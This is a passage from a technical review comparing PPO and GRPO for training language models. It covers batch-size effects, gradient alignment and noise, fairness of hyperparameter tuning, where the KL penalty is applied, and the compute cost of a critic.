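At small batch sizes, GRPO also had small groups. With a batch of 4 in mathematics, it compared two replies to each of two prompts. Wei and colleagues checked whether other group sizes would have given more accurate gradients. In mathematics, groups of 16 were close to the best at every batch size they measured. The same was true in the control tasks at a batch size of 4,096, so a poor choice of group size is unlikely to explain the results with large batches.

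### Longer episodes in the control tasks

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues could change episode length while keeping the rest of the problem the same. GRPO here means Dr. GRPO. Each entry gives the result at the largest batch sizes. Where GRPO led or the methods tied, the entry also gives the batch size at which the lead or tie began.

| Task | Actions per episode | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
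|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO leads |
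| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO leads | PPO leads |

Longer episodes generally favoured PPO. In Pendulum, GRPO was ahead at every batch size when an episode lasted five actions. With 200 actions, it needed 65,536 trajectories per update to overtake the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO. HalfCheetah, which has six controls to Pendulum's one, was harder for GRPO at the longer episode lengths, and two versions of PPO kept their lead to the end.

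The HalfCheetah result with 200 actions does not fit this pattern neatly, because the heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead at a batch size of only 256. Longer episodes make a critic more useful, but they also let an inaccurate critic do more harm to the policy.

Most of the critic's benefit did not depend on bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues also trained PPO with $\lambda=1$, which removes bootstrapping. It scored within 0.004 of the $\alpha=1.5$ version at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO did best at $\lambda=1$, and with the stable training of Open-Reasoner-Zero.

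The language results are weaker evidence that harder tasks favour PPO. With $\alpha=0.5$, GRPO matched PPO at a batch size of 1,024 in mathematics and 2,048 in the terminal tasks. But Wei and colleagues tested no terminal batches between 512 and 2,048, so GRPO could have caught up at almost the same batch size in both. The difference between the tasks is clearer with $\alpha=1.5$, where GRPO matched PPO at 256 in mathematics but was still 5.9 points behind at 512 in the terminal tasks. The models, rewards and training procedure also differed between the two tasks, so task length may not be the cause.

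### Why batch size can reverse the ranking

Wei and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing how closely each method's gradient estimate matches the direction of the true policy gradient. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate from one trajectory and $\hat g_B$ the average estimate from a batch. A gradient's overall length has little effect on the updates made by common optimisers, so its direction matters most. The cosine of the angle between $\hat g_B$ and $g$ measures how well their directions agree. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

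Two quantities determine the expected cosine. The alignment $c$ shows how well the method's average gradient points along the true one, and the noise scale $v$ shows how much the estimates scatter around that average:

$$c=\cos\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\,g\right),\qquad v=\frac{B\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_B)}{\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2}$$

The part of the batch gradient that points along $g$ has an average length of $c\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert$. Noise adds length in other directions, so the mean squared length of the whole gradient is $\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2(1+v/B)$. Dividing the first length by the square root of the second quantity gives the approximation

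$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B,g)\right]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+v/B}}$$

Noise dominates when the batch is much smaller than $v$, and quadrupling the batch then roughly doubles the cosine. Once the batch is much larger than $v$, the cosine levels off at $c$, because a larger batch reduces noise but does not correct the direction of the average gradient.

Dr. GRPO's average gradient points in exactly the same direction as the true gradient, so $c=1$, but its estimates can be noisy. A bootstrapping critic can reduce the noise, but its errors lower $c$. In an invented example, GRPO has a noise scale of 1,000, PPO with heavy bootstrapping has $c=0.8$ and $v=100$, and PPO with light bootstrapping has $c=0.95$ and $v=200$.

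| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Both versions of PPO point closer to the true gradient with 100 trajectories. GRPO catches the heavily bootstrapped version at 1,500, and by 10,000 it is well ahead. It does not catch the lightly bootstrapped version until about 7,200, and its lead after that is so small that a training experiment would probably show a tie. The crossover comes from setting the two cosines equal:

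$$B^*=\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,v_{\text{GRPO}}-c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2-c_{\text{PPO}}^2}$$

For heavy bootstrapping, this is $(0.64\times1{,}000-100)/0.36=1{,}500$. If both noise scales doubled, the crossover would double too.

Longer episodes can raise the noise scale because a single reward is credited to more actions. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from one episode is its reward times the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over its $H$ actions. The terms for different actions are uncorrelated, so their expected squared lengths add. If each expected squared length is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $CH$. This bound grows linearly with $H$, but the actual variance may grow more slowly.

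### Gradient measurements

Wei and colleagues tested this account on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. They measured $c$ and $v$ with batches of 65,536 and used the formula to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The formula described the effect of batch size very well, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

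In HalfCheetah, every PPO version had lower alignment than GRPO, and with heavy bootstrapping, alignment fell further as training went on. PPO had less noise in exchange in 66 of 90 comparisons, but in the other 24 the critic made the average direction worse without reducing the relative noise.

GRPO's noise scale rose with the length of the episode in both tasks.

| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
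|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

In Pendulum, the noise scale grew 34-fold between 5 and 25 actions but only by a fifth between 25 and 200, so a simple rule such as doubling the batch when the task doubles in length would not fit. The noise scale was 4 to 11 times larger in HalfCheetah than in Pendulum, which is consistent with GRPO's greater difficulty there.

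The link to language models is less direct. The control runs used an optimiser that takes steps of fixed length along the gradient, so a better cosine leads to faster improvement, at least for small steps. The language runs used AdamW, which rescales the update to each parameter, and some of their updates used replies from an older policy. Their scores changed with batch size as the account predicts, but Wei and colleagues did not measure the trade-off between alignment and noise in those runs.

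### Computing cost

A critic is worth the extra computation if it lets a developer train with fewer trajectories. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 33.8 with a batch of 128, slightly more than GRPO's 32.9 with a batch of 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 hours on an H100 GPU and the GRPO run needed 342. At the largest batch size, where the scores were tied, GRPO needed 18 to 29 per cent less computation than PPO. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch of 1,024 had the highest average score and used less computation than any run with a larger batch.

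The estimates include generating the trajectories, training both networks and copying the updated policy to the machines that generate text. They leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 0.5 GPU-hours in mathematics and 50 in the terminal tasks. Adding those 50 hours to the small PPO run brings it to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half the GRPO run's total. A developer who trains several policies could use the same pretrained critic for all of them, as Wei and colleagues did.

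Pretraining the critic also used trajectories that the batch-size comparison does not count. In mathematics, it used 3,200 replies. Policy training with a batch size of 4 used another 3,200, so PPO had twice as many replies as GRPO. This weakens the result at the smallest batch size but probably does not reverse it. At that size, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 43.0 after 6,400 replies in total, while GRPO needed 12,800 replies, with a batch size of 16, to reach 43.3. In the terminal tasks, pretraining used 16,000 trajectories, compared with 25,600 in the smallest policy run.

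The estimates for the terminal tasks also leave out the processors that run the agent's commands. Processor use would rise roughly in proportion to batch size, so including it would favour the small PPO run over the larger GRPO run. Generating trajectories already made up about 80 per cent of GRPO's estimated GPU time in these tasks. A critic that reduces the number of trajectories needed is more useful when each one takes this much compute.

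### Hidden information and other limits

The critics in the language tasks received information that the policy did not, as in some of the BPCO experiments. In mathematics they received the reference answer and a worked solution, and in the terminal tasks the grading tests and the intended final state of the machine.

Wei and colleagues trained PPO with an ordinary critic on mathematics at batch sizes from 16 to 4,096. By the last token of a reply, the informed critic explained 97 per cent of the variance in the reward, compared with 53 per cent for the ordinary one. However, the policies were almost equally accurate, differing by no more than 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 points on the average of the five test benchmarks.

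Hidden information therefore explains little of PPO's result in that experiment, which used only $\alpha=1.5$. More heavily bootstrapped versions rely more on the critic's predictions and might lose more performance without the answers. There was no such experiment on the terminal tasks, where PPO had its largest leads. Seeing the grading tests may be especially useful to a critic that has to judge a half-finished sequence of commands.

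Each terminal result also comes from a single training run. Wei and colleagues evaluated each final agent eight times, which measures how much scores vary between evaluations but not between training runs. They used one starting model for mathematics and one for the terminal tasks, so the batch sizes at which GRPO caught up may not apply to larger or stronger models.

The experiment fixed the number of policy updates for each task, so a larger batch also meant more training data. In mathematics, a run with a batch of 4 used 3,200 replies for policy training, while one with a batch of 4,096 used about 3.3 million. The results show which method did better after the same number of updates at a given batch size, but not whether GRPO would also catch up with a small batch if it trained for longer.

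## Whether both methods were tuned equally and differed only in the critic

In DeepSeek's own comparison of PPO and GRPO, the result depended heavily on one PPO setting, $\lambda$. In a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used both methods to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters (2.4 billion active at a time), on the MATH task. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$ but nearly matched it at $\lambda=1$. DeepSeek describes 0.95 as the default in most open-source versions of PPO, so a researcher who kept the default would have concluded that GRPO was much better.

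DeepSeek published the results as training curves and did not report repeat runs, so the small gap at $\lambda=1$ could be due to chance. The large gap at $\lambda=0.95$ is more credible. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that higher values of $\lambda$ worked better, and the way GAE is calculated explains why.

### Why the default fails on long replies

If the only reward $R$ arrives at the end of the reply and $\gamma=1$, the GAE advantage of a token that is $n$ tokens before the end can be written as

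$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{n}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n}\lambda^{l-1}V_\phi(s_{t+l})-V_\phi(s_t)$$

The weights on the reward and on the critic's later predictions add up to 1, so any weight the reward loses goes to those predictions. The table gives the reward's weight, $\lambda^n$.

| λ | 10 tokens before the end | 100 tokens before | 1,000 tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | practically 0 |
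| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\lambda=0.95$, half of the weight on the critic's later predictions falls on the next 14 tokens. The advantage of an early token therefore depends mostly on whether the critic's prediction rises or falls over the next sentence or so.

This would work if the critic could identify good sentences, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a critic can predict rewards well while barely distinguishing between possible next steps. In the extreme case, the critic learns only how hard the problem is and predicts the same value $v$ at every token, so the formula reduces to $\lambda^n(R-v)$. For a correct reply of 400 tokens with $v=0.25$, the last token has an advantage of 0.75, the token 100 places earlier has 0.004, and the first token has about a billionth. The model would therefore learn almost nothing about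 how to begin a solution.

At $\lambda=1$, the same critic gives every token an advantage of 0.75, as Dr. GRPO would if the group's success rate were 0.25. This probably explains why PPO came so close to GRPO at $\lambda=1$ in DeepSeek's experiment. A critic that estimates only the problem's difficulty can replace a group average, but it can't support heavy bootstrapping.

Another reason DeepSeek gives for avoiding critics is that a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts its earlier work, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial reply. This is plausible, but the MATH experiment did not test it separately. The argument also applies mainly to predictions made partway through a reply, which matter much less when $\lambda=1$.

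### Default settings on both sides

Comparing GRPO with PPO at $\lambda=0.95$ is a poor test of critics on long replies, but it is still informative for a developer who has time for only one training run and plans to use the defaults. DeepSeek argues that PPO can match GRPO when well tuned, but that the tuning and the critic both require extra computation, which gives a practical advantage to a method that works without a hyperparameter search.

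The advantage has shrunk, though, because researchers have published better settings. A developer who reads that $\lambda=1$ works well can use it from the start, as Open-Reasoner-Zero and Search-R1 did. Other PPO settings, such as the critic's learning rate and pretraining, still need attention.

GRPO's results also depend on its settings. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several strengths of KL penalty. GRPO did best at $\beta=0.0075$ and 0.01, and clearly worse at 0.04, the value Shao and colleagues used when they introduced the method. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. A comparison that copied the original GRPO settings could therefore have unfairly favored the critic-based method.

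The clipping range varies even more. DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, instead of the 0.2 common in PPO. With $\epsilon=10$, a token with a positive advantage can become 11 times as likely before clipping applies. The lower limit would be −9, but a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so tokens with negative advantages are never clipped. DeepSeek says the choice is crucial, because a low limit removes the gradient for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable. GRPO's performance therefore depends on its settings, although it may need less tuning than PPO.

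### How unequal search creates a winner

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies from one configuration to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A researcher tries ten configurations of a new method and reports the best, but runs the old method only once. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average maximum of ten draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The new method will therefore lead by

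$$1.54\times1.5\approx2.3\text{ points}$$

on average. It will come out ahead in 10 of every 11 such experiments, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to have the highest score.

| Configurations tried for the new method | Average lead over one run of an equal method |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

The standard deviation of 1.5 is an assumption, but the resulting leads are similar in size to many published ones. Three of S3AC's four leads over GRPO-X were below 2.3 points, as was GenAC's lead over GRPO. Unequal search did not necessarily produce those results, but readers need to know how many configurations were tried for each method before they can interpret a lead of one or two points.

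The method with the larger search doesn't always win. Under the same assumptions, NVIDIA's longer search for PPO would have gained PPO about 1.5 points more than RLOO gained from its own search, but RLOO still won.

Tuning is often informal. A team that has spent months developing a method has usually tried many settings before the runs it reports, while the baseline may get only a short search at the end, or none. Counting only the configurations in the final experiment would miss most of this difference in tuning.

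### Fairer ways to search

The simplest remedy is to give both methods the same number of trials, but the trials must also cover the settings that matter for each. Ten runs of PPO with different learning rates, all at $\lambda=0.95$, would not correct the problem in DeepSeek's experiment. Giving both methods identical settings does not solve the problem either, because some settings affect only one of them.

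Researchers also need separate data for choosing a configuration and for reporting its score. Scores vary between configurations partly because of real differences in quality and partly because of luck on a particular set of questions. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the luck has one of 0.9, which together give the 1.5 used above. The best of ten configurations will then appear 2.3 points better than average, but only 1.5 of those points are real. Testing on new questions removes the other 0.8 but leaves the real gain from a longer search, so both methods still need the same number of trials.

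A more informative approach is to plot performance against the size of the search. A researcher runs $N$ randomly chosen configurations and sorts their scores from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(N)}$. The expected best score from a smaller search of $k$ configurations is then

$$E_k=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\,s_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the configuration ranked $i$ is the best of $k$ drawn at random. In an invented example, five GRPO configurations score 44, 46, 47, 47 and 48, and five PPO configurations score 35, 38, 44, 47 and 50.

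| Configurations tried | GRPO, expected best | PPO, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 42.8 |
| 2 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 50.0 |

GRPO is the better choice for a developer who can run only one or two tuning trials, and PPO is better from three onwards. A single pair of scores would not show this, but a curve of performance against search size would. The curve would also help settle the argument over DeepSeek's result by showing how much search PPO needs to match GRPO. When trials of the two methods take different amounts of compute, GPU-hours measure search size better than the number of trials does.

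### A study with equal numbers of trials

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google Research, set out to fix unequal tuning in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They describe the hyperparameter search in the Cohere study as "somewhat limited". Their own experiment covered more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI processors. The algorithms included PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and DPO (the paper gives the total as both 16 and 17, and its results table lists 18).

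For each task, every algorithm started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tasks were TL;DR and Anthropic's HH data, each with a learned reward model, and a second version of TL;DR with a rule-based reward. Spangher and colleagues consulted the methods' developers, then chose three settings for each algorithm and tried three values of each, which makes 27 combinations per algorithm and task. They selected the best runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts, then measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

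| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Actor-critic | 53 | 55 | 56 | 59 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 62 | 64 | 67 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |

The entries are win rates in per cent. GRPO led PPO by 6 to 17 points and was among the top three algorithms in every column. PPO had the same number of configurations as GRPO, so the result is better evidence against PPO than a comparison with an untuned baseline would be.

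The search was the same size for each algorithm, but it covered less relevant settings for PPO. Spangher and colleagues varied the policy's learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty for all the algorithms. The third setting was group size (10, 20 or 50) for GRPO and sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the policy picks its next token, for PPO. They did not vary $\lambda$ or the critic's learning rate. If $\lambda$ stayed at 0.95, PPO may have had the same handicap as in DeepSeek's default run, although the handicap would have been milder on short summaries.

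The ranges tested may also have been too narrow, since some of the best values were at the edge and better ones may lie beyond it. GRPO did best at the lowest learning rate, $10^{-7}$, on all three combinations of task and reward, and PPO did so on two of them. PPO's best temperature on both versions of TL;DR was 2, the highest value tested. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their search was small compared with the number of possible settings, and that concentrating on one algorithm might have improved that algorithm's results.

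Their results offer little support for their view that PPO does badly because it restricts policy updates too heavily. The actor-critic method also trains a critic but does not use PPO's clipping, and it scored within two points of PPO in every column. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that clipping made no meaningful difference. The common feature of the two weak methods is the critic, or perhaps the way it was trained.

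The results for REINFORCE with a baseline complicate that reading. It beat PPO by 7 to 12 points and was close to GRPO except on TL;DR with the larger judge. Spangher and colleagues describe its baseline as typically the expected value of the state, which is what a critic predicts, but it is unclear from their description whether they estimated it with a trained network or used a simple average of rewards. If they trained a network, the method was in effect critic-based training at $\lambda=1$, and its success would match DeepSeek's finding. If they used a simple average, the result would support dropping the critic.

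### Other changes that come with the critic

Even perfectly tuned versions of PPO and GRPO usually differ in more than the critic, because developers tend to adopt other customary choices along with each method.

| Choice | Common practice in PPO | Common practice in group-relative methods |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Subtracted from each token's reward | A separate term in GRPO's loss, absent from DAPO |
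| Averaging of the loss | Over all tokens | Within each reply first in GRPO, over all tokens in DAPO |
| Scaling of advantages | Over the batch | By the group's standard deviation in GRPO |
| Clipping range | Same limit in both directions | The same in GRPO, a higher upper limit in DAPO |
| Bonus for varied output (entropy bonus) | Often included | Usually absent |
| Groups with identical rewards | No filtering | Kept in GRPO, discarded in DAPO |

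None of these choices depends on having a critic. A developer could combine PPO with any of them, although filtering groups or using the group's standard deviation would require several replies per prompt.

The position of the KL penalty especially affects long replies. PPO subtracts a penalty at every token, so the total penalty grows with length. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the average divergence is 0.02 per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens loses 0.2 from its reward and one of 10,000 tokens loses 2. The longer reply's total would be negative even with the full reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of a reply, so it stays at 0.0002 for either length. DeepSeek suggests that PPO's version may therefore discourage long reasoning. If it does, GRPO could score higher in a comparison because of where the penalty is applied.

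The strength of the KL penalty can still differ between two methods that use the same $\beta$. In a group with one correct reply out of four, GRPO divides the advantages by 0.433, making them 2.3 times larger, but doesn't scale the KL term. Relative to the reward, the penalty is then less than half as strong as in Dr. GRPO with the same $\beta$ and KL term.

The averaging method changes how much each reply counts. With one reply of 100 tokens and another of 900, GRPO gives each reply half of the total weight, so a token in the short reply counts nine times as much as one in the long reply. Averaging over all tokens instead gives the long reply 90 per cent of the weight.

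Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several of these choices one at a time. They used a single training framework and four Qwen3 models: two base models and two "aligned" models that had already received further training. The easy, medium and hard training sets each had 5,000 mathematics problems. None of the experiments used a critic, so any differences between runs came from the other choices.

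| Change | Effect on base models | Effect on aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit | Little effect, sometimes harmful | Consistent improvement |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens | Better, especially on hard problems | Worse in most tests |

A PPO run that averages over all tokens would therefore have an advantage over standard GRPO on a base model and a disadvantage on an aligned one, even if its critic contributed nothing. The best upper clipping limit also varied with model size. Among the aligned models, the 4-billion-parameter one did best at 0.32, the highest value tested, and the 8-billion-parameter one at 0.28.

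Dividing by the standard deviation mattered most on easy problems, where nearly all replies earn the same reward. Removing this step made training on those problems more stable but made little difference on hard ones. Liu and colleagues got their best results on base models by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

Lite PPO combines this scaling with averaging over all tokens and, despite its name, has no critic. It beat both GRPO and DAPO on the base models, so two changes unrelated to the critic were enough to alter the ranking. The evidence consists of training curves for one family of models, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

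Another DAPO component, overlong filtering, ignores replies that reach the length limit before they finish. Liu and colleagues found that it helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens but helped little at 20,000. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a paper on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning agent, reports that filtering did not help and increased the share of overlong replies. The paper suggests that many of those replies may have been repetitive, so ignoring them removed a useful penalty.

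A method's name does not always identify its settings. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, part of the documentation for a copy of the training library verl, lists three changes for switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO: the scaling of advantages, the averaging of the loss and the KL term. A user who makes all three changes and sees an improvement can't tell which one caused it.

The cleanest way to isolate the critic's effect is to change only the advantage calculation and keep the code and actor objective the same, as Shan and colleagues did. The actor objective matters because its clipping rule alone can determine whether training collapses, as Qi and colleagues found.

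### Lian's Countdown experiment

Lian used PPO, GRPO and DAPO to train the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the Countdown game, in which the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Lian then tested the trained models on four general benchmarks, with the same evaluation software and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The benchmarks included BBH, which contains varied reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions with up to ten options.

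| Model | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 23.3 | 35.3 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 50.3 | 25.1 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 34.8 |
| GRPO | 50.8 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| DAPO without dynamic sampling | 53.3 | 25.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 36.4 |

GRPO's average is 0.3 points above PPO's, but PPO scores higher on MATH. DAPO's average is about 1.2 points above GRPO's, although both take their baseline from the group. In this experiment, the differences between GRPO and DAPO changed the average more than switching from PPO to GRPO did.

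This version of DAPO differs from GRPO in its clipping range, its averaging over all tokens and its lack of a KL penalty. The table can't show how much each contributed. PPO already averages over all tokens, so running it with DAPO's clipping range and no KL penalty would test the critic much better. Without that run, DAPO's lead over PPO is weak evidence about whether a critic is useful.

The tuning was also uneven. Lian varied the learning rate and entropy bonus for PPO, and the group size and KL penalty for GRPO. For DAPO, Lian varied the group size, the KL penalty and dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose rewards are all the same. Lian does not state PPO's value of $\lambda$. If it was 0.95, the PPO score may be too low. The entropy bonus reduced PPO's accuracy in a separate test, so PPO was at a further disadvantage if the benchmarked model included it.

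Dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and made each training step over 25 per cent longer. Lian suggests that it can remove correct replies and leave the model to learn from worse ones. DAPO as usually described discards whole groups of replies, not individual correct ones, so this explanation may apply only to Lian's version. Even so, not every part of a successful method necessarily helps.

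The experiment also measures transfer from a narrow game to other subjects, which is different from learning the game well. It used a small model, which all three methods improved by only a few points. It is useful mainly as an example of how the results of a comparison presented as PPO against GRPO and DAPO can depend on choices unrelated to the critic.

### Why results tables from software libraries mislead

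*Algorithm Baselines* lists scores, mostly on GSM8K, for many models and methods run with verl, the open-source training library that Lian also used. The selection below shows how easily such a table can mislead developers who want a quick comparison.

| Model | Method | Hardware | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GRPO | NVIDIA | 89.0 |
| deepseek-llm-7b-chat | PPO (Megatron) | NVIDIA | 69.5 |
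| deepseek-llm-7b-chat | PPO | AMD | 70.5 |
| deepseek-llm-7b-chat | GRPO | AMD | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | NVIDIA | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GRPO with LoRA | NVIDIA | 54.3 |

In the first two rows, GRPO scores 19.5 points higher than PPO with 7-billion-parameter models, but the models are different and had different abilities before training. In the last two rows, which use the same model, PPO scores 2.4 points higher. The GRPO run in that pair used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, while the PPO row lists no such restriction.

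The two AMD rows are the closest match, with GRPO ahead of PPO by 0.9 points. But the same model trained with PPO scored 70.5 on AMD hardware and 69.5 on NVIDIA hardware with the Megatron training software, so the two PPO runs differed by slightly more than PPO and GRPO did. All three scores count only answers written after a particular marker. A model that solved a problem but used another format got no credit, so some of the gap could reflect formatting instead of mathematics.

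Log names in nano-verl's published copy of this table show further differences. The PPO run for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used a batch size of 256, while a PPO run for a Gemma model used 512. The published table shows neither number.

Defaults also change. In May 2025, verl's developers set the default entropy bonus to zero, so the same PPO command can produce different results before and after that update. Software errors, such as the rounding problem in Hugging Face's RLOO trainer, can have larger effects.

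Scores also depend on the test procedure. Lian tested one small reasoning model, MobileLLM-R1-950M, with different limits on answer length. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 52.2 per cent with a limit of 2,500 tokens to 73.4 per cent with 16,000. Two published scores can therefore differ by 21 points because of the token limit alone, which is far more than most of the reported gaps between PPO and GRPO.

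## Whether both methods had the same compute budget

PPO and GRPO can train with unequal resources even when both are well tuned. Researchers often give two methods "the same budget", but this can mean the same number of policy updates, prompts, trajectories or generated tokens, or the same GPU-hours or peak memory. Matching one of these usually leaves others unequal, and the choice of which to match can determine which method performs better.

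Suppose GRPO and PPO both train on 1,024 replies per update. GRPO samples 16 replies to each of 64 prompts, and PPO samples one reply to each of 1,024 prompts. Over the same number of updates, PPO uses 16 times as many prompts. If both methods use 64 prompts per update instead, GRPO still trains on 1,024 replies but PPO trains on only 64. If both use 1,024 prompts, GRPO has to generate 16,384 replies.

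| Matched quantity | What can still differ | Method it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | Replies per update | Whichever uses more replies per update, often the group-relative one |
| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Group-relative |
| Trajectories | Number of prompts, reply length, cost of the critic | Critic-based |
| Generated tokens | Number of prompts, cost of the critic | Critic-based |
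| GPU-hours | Memory, efficiency of the code | Group-relative, unless the critic saves enough generation |
| Peak memory | Training time | Group-relative |

In NVIDIA's comparison of PPO and RLOO, the two methods used different numbers of replies per update. Qi and colleagues compared BPCO and Dr. GRPO using the same number of replies per update, but they did not match the number of prompts or adjust for the compute used by the critic.

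If one method learns to write longer replies, two methods can sample the same number of replies but generate different numbers of tokens. In the Cohere experiment on HH with Llama, the trained RLOO model's replies were more than three times as long as the PPO model's, so with an equal number of replies, RLOO would have been generating far more tokens by the end of training.

Even the number of trajectories is ambiguous. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, count only the replies that GRPO trains on, after discarding groups with identical rewards. If each group has 16 replies and the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, a method that replaces the discarded groups generates about 1.8 replies for every one it uses. Their count for PPO also omits the replies used to train the critic during a 30-step warm-up, which come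 to 61,440 at a batch size of 2,048.

### What a critic costs

A rough count of arithmetic operations shows how much computation a critic adds. Running a token through a network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on the token takes about six, because it adds a backward pass that needs roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. The following illustrative estimate assumes a verifier, one training pass over each batch, and a critic and reference model the same size as the policy.

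| Work per token and parameter | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the reply | 2 | 2 |
| Running the reference model | 2 | 2 |
| Training the policy | 6 | 6 |
| Predicting values with the critic | – | 2 |
| Training the critic | – | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

PPO therefore needs 1.8 times as much arithmetic as GRPO. With the arithmetic PPO uses on 1,024 replies, GRPO could train on about 1,840, or 16 replies to each of 115 prompts. Without a reference model, the totals are 8 for GRPO and 16 for PPO, so PPO needs twice as much.

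The difference in GPU-hours is usually smaller, because generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves. A model generates each reply one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory at every step. When few replies are in progress, the processor sits idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Training uses the processor far better because it can process all the tokens of a finished reply together.

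If generation takes a share $s$ of GRPO's time, the remaining $1-s$ covers the other eight operations. The critic adds eight more, which take about the same time again, so

$$\frac{\text{PPO time}}{\text{GRPO time}}\approx s+2(1-s)=2-s$$

PPO takes 1.5 times as long as GRPO when generation takes half of GRPO's time, and 1.2 times as long when generation takes 80 per cent. These ratios hold if the critic runs as efficiently as the policy's training and the stages run one after another.

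Agents are near the upper end of that range. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, reports that generating trajectories took 81.8 per cent of the total time when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on software tasks, even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training. Wei and colleagues' estimates for terminal agents also fit the formula fairly well, with PPO needing 1.2 to 1.4 times as many GPU-hours as GRPO at the largest batch size. The formula never exceeds 2, so the threefold speed-up that Hugging Face measured for RLOO was probably due partly to differences in the code.

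PPO's critic takes up the same amount of GPU memory however long generation lasts, so PPO can be only slightly slower than GRPO and still not fit on the same GPUs. For a developer with a fixed number of GPUs, the extra memory can matter more than the extra training time.

### More prompts or more replies

A group-relative method also has to divide its replies between prompts. In *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the sampling budget $C$ is the product of the prompts per update $P$, the replies per prompt $G$ and the number of updates $M$:

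$$C=P\times G\times M$$

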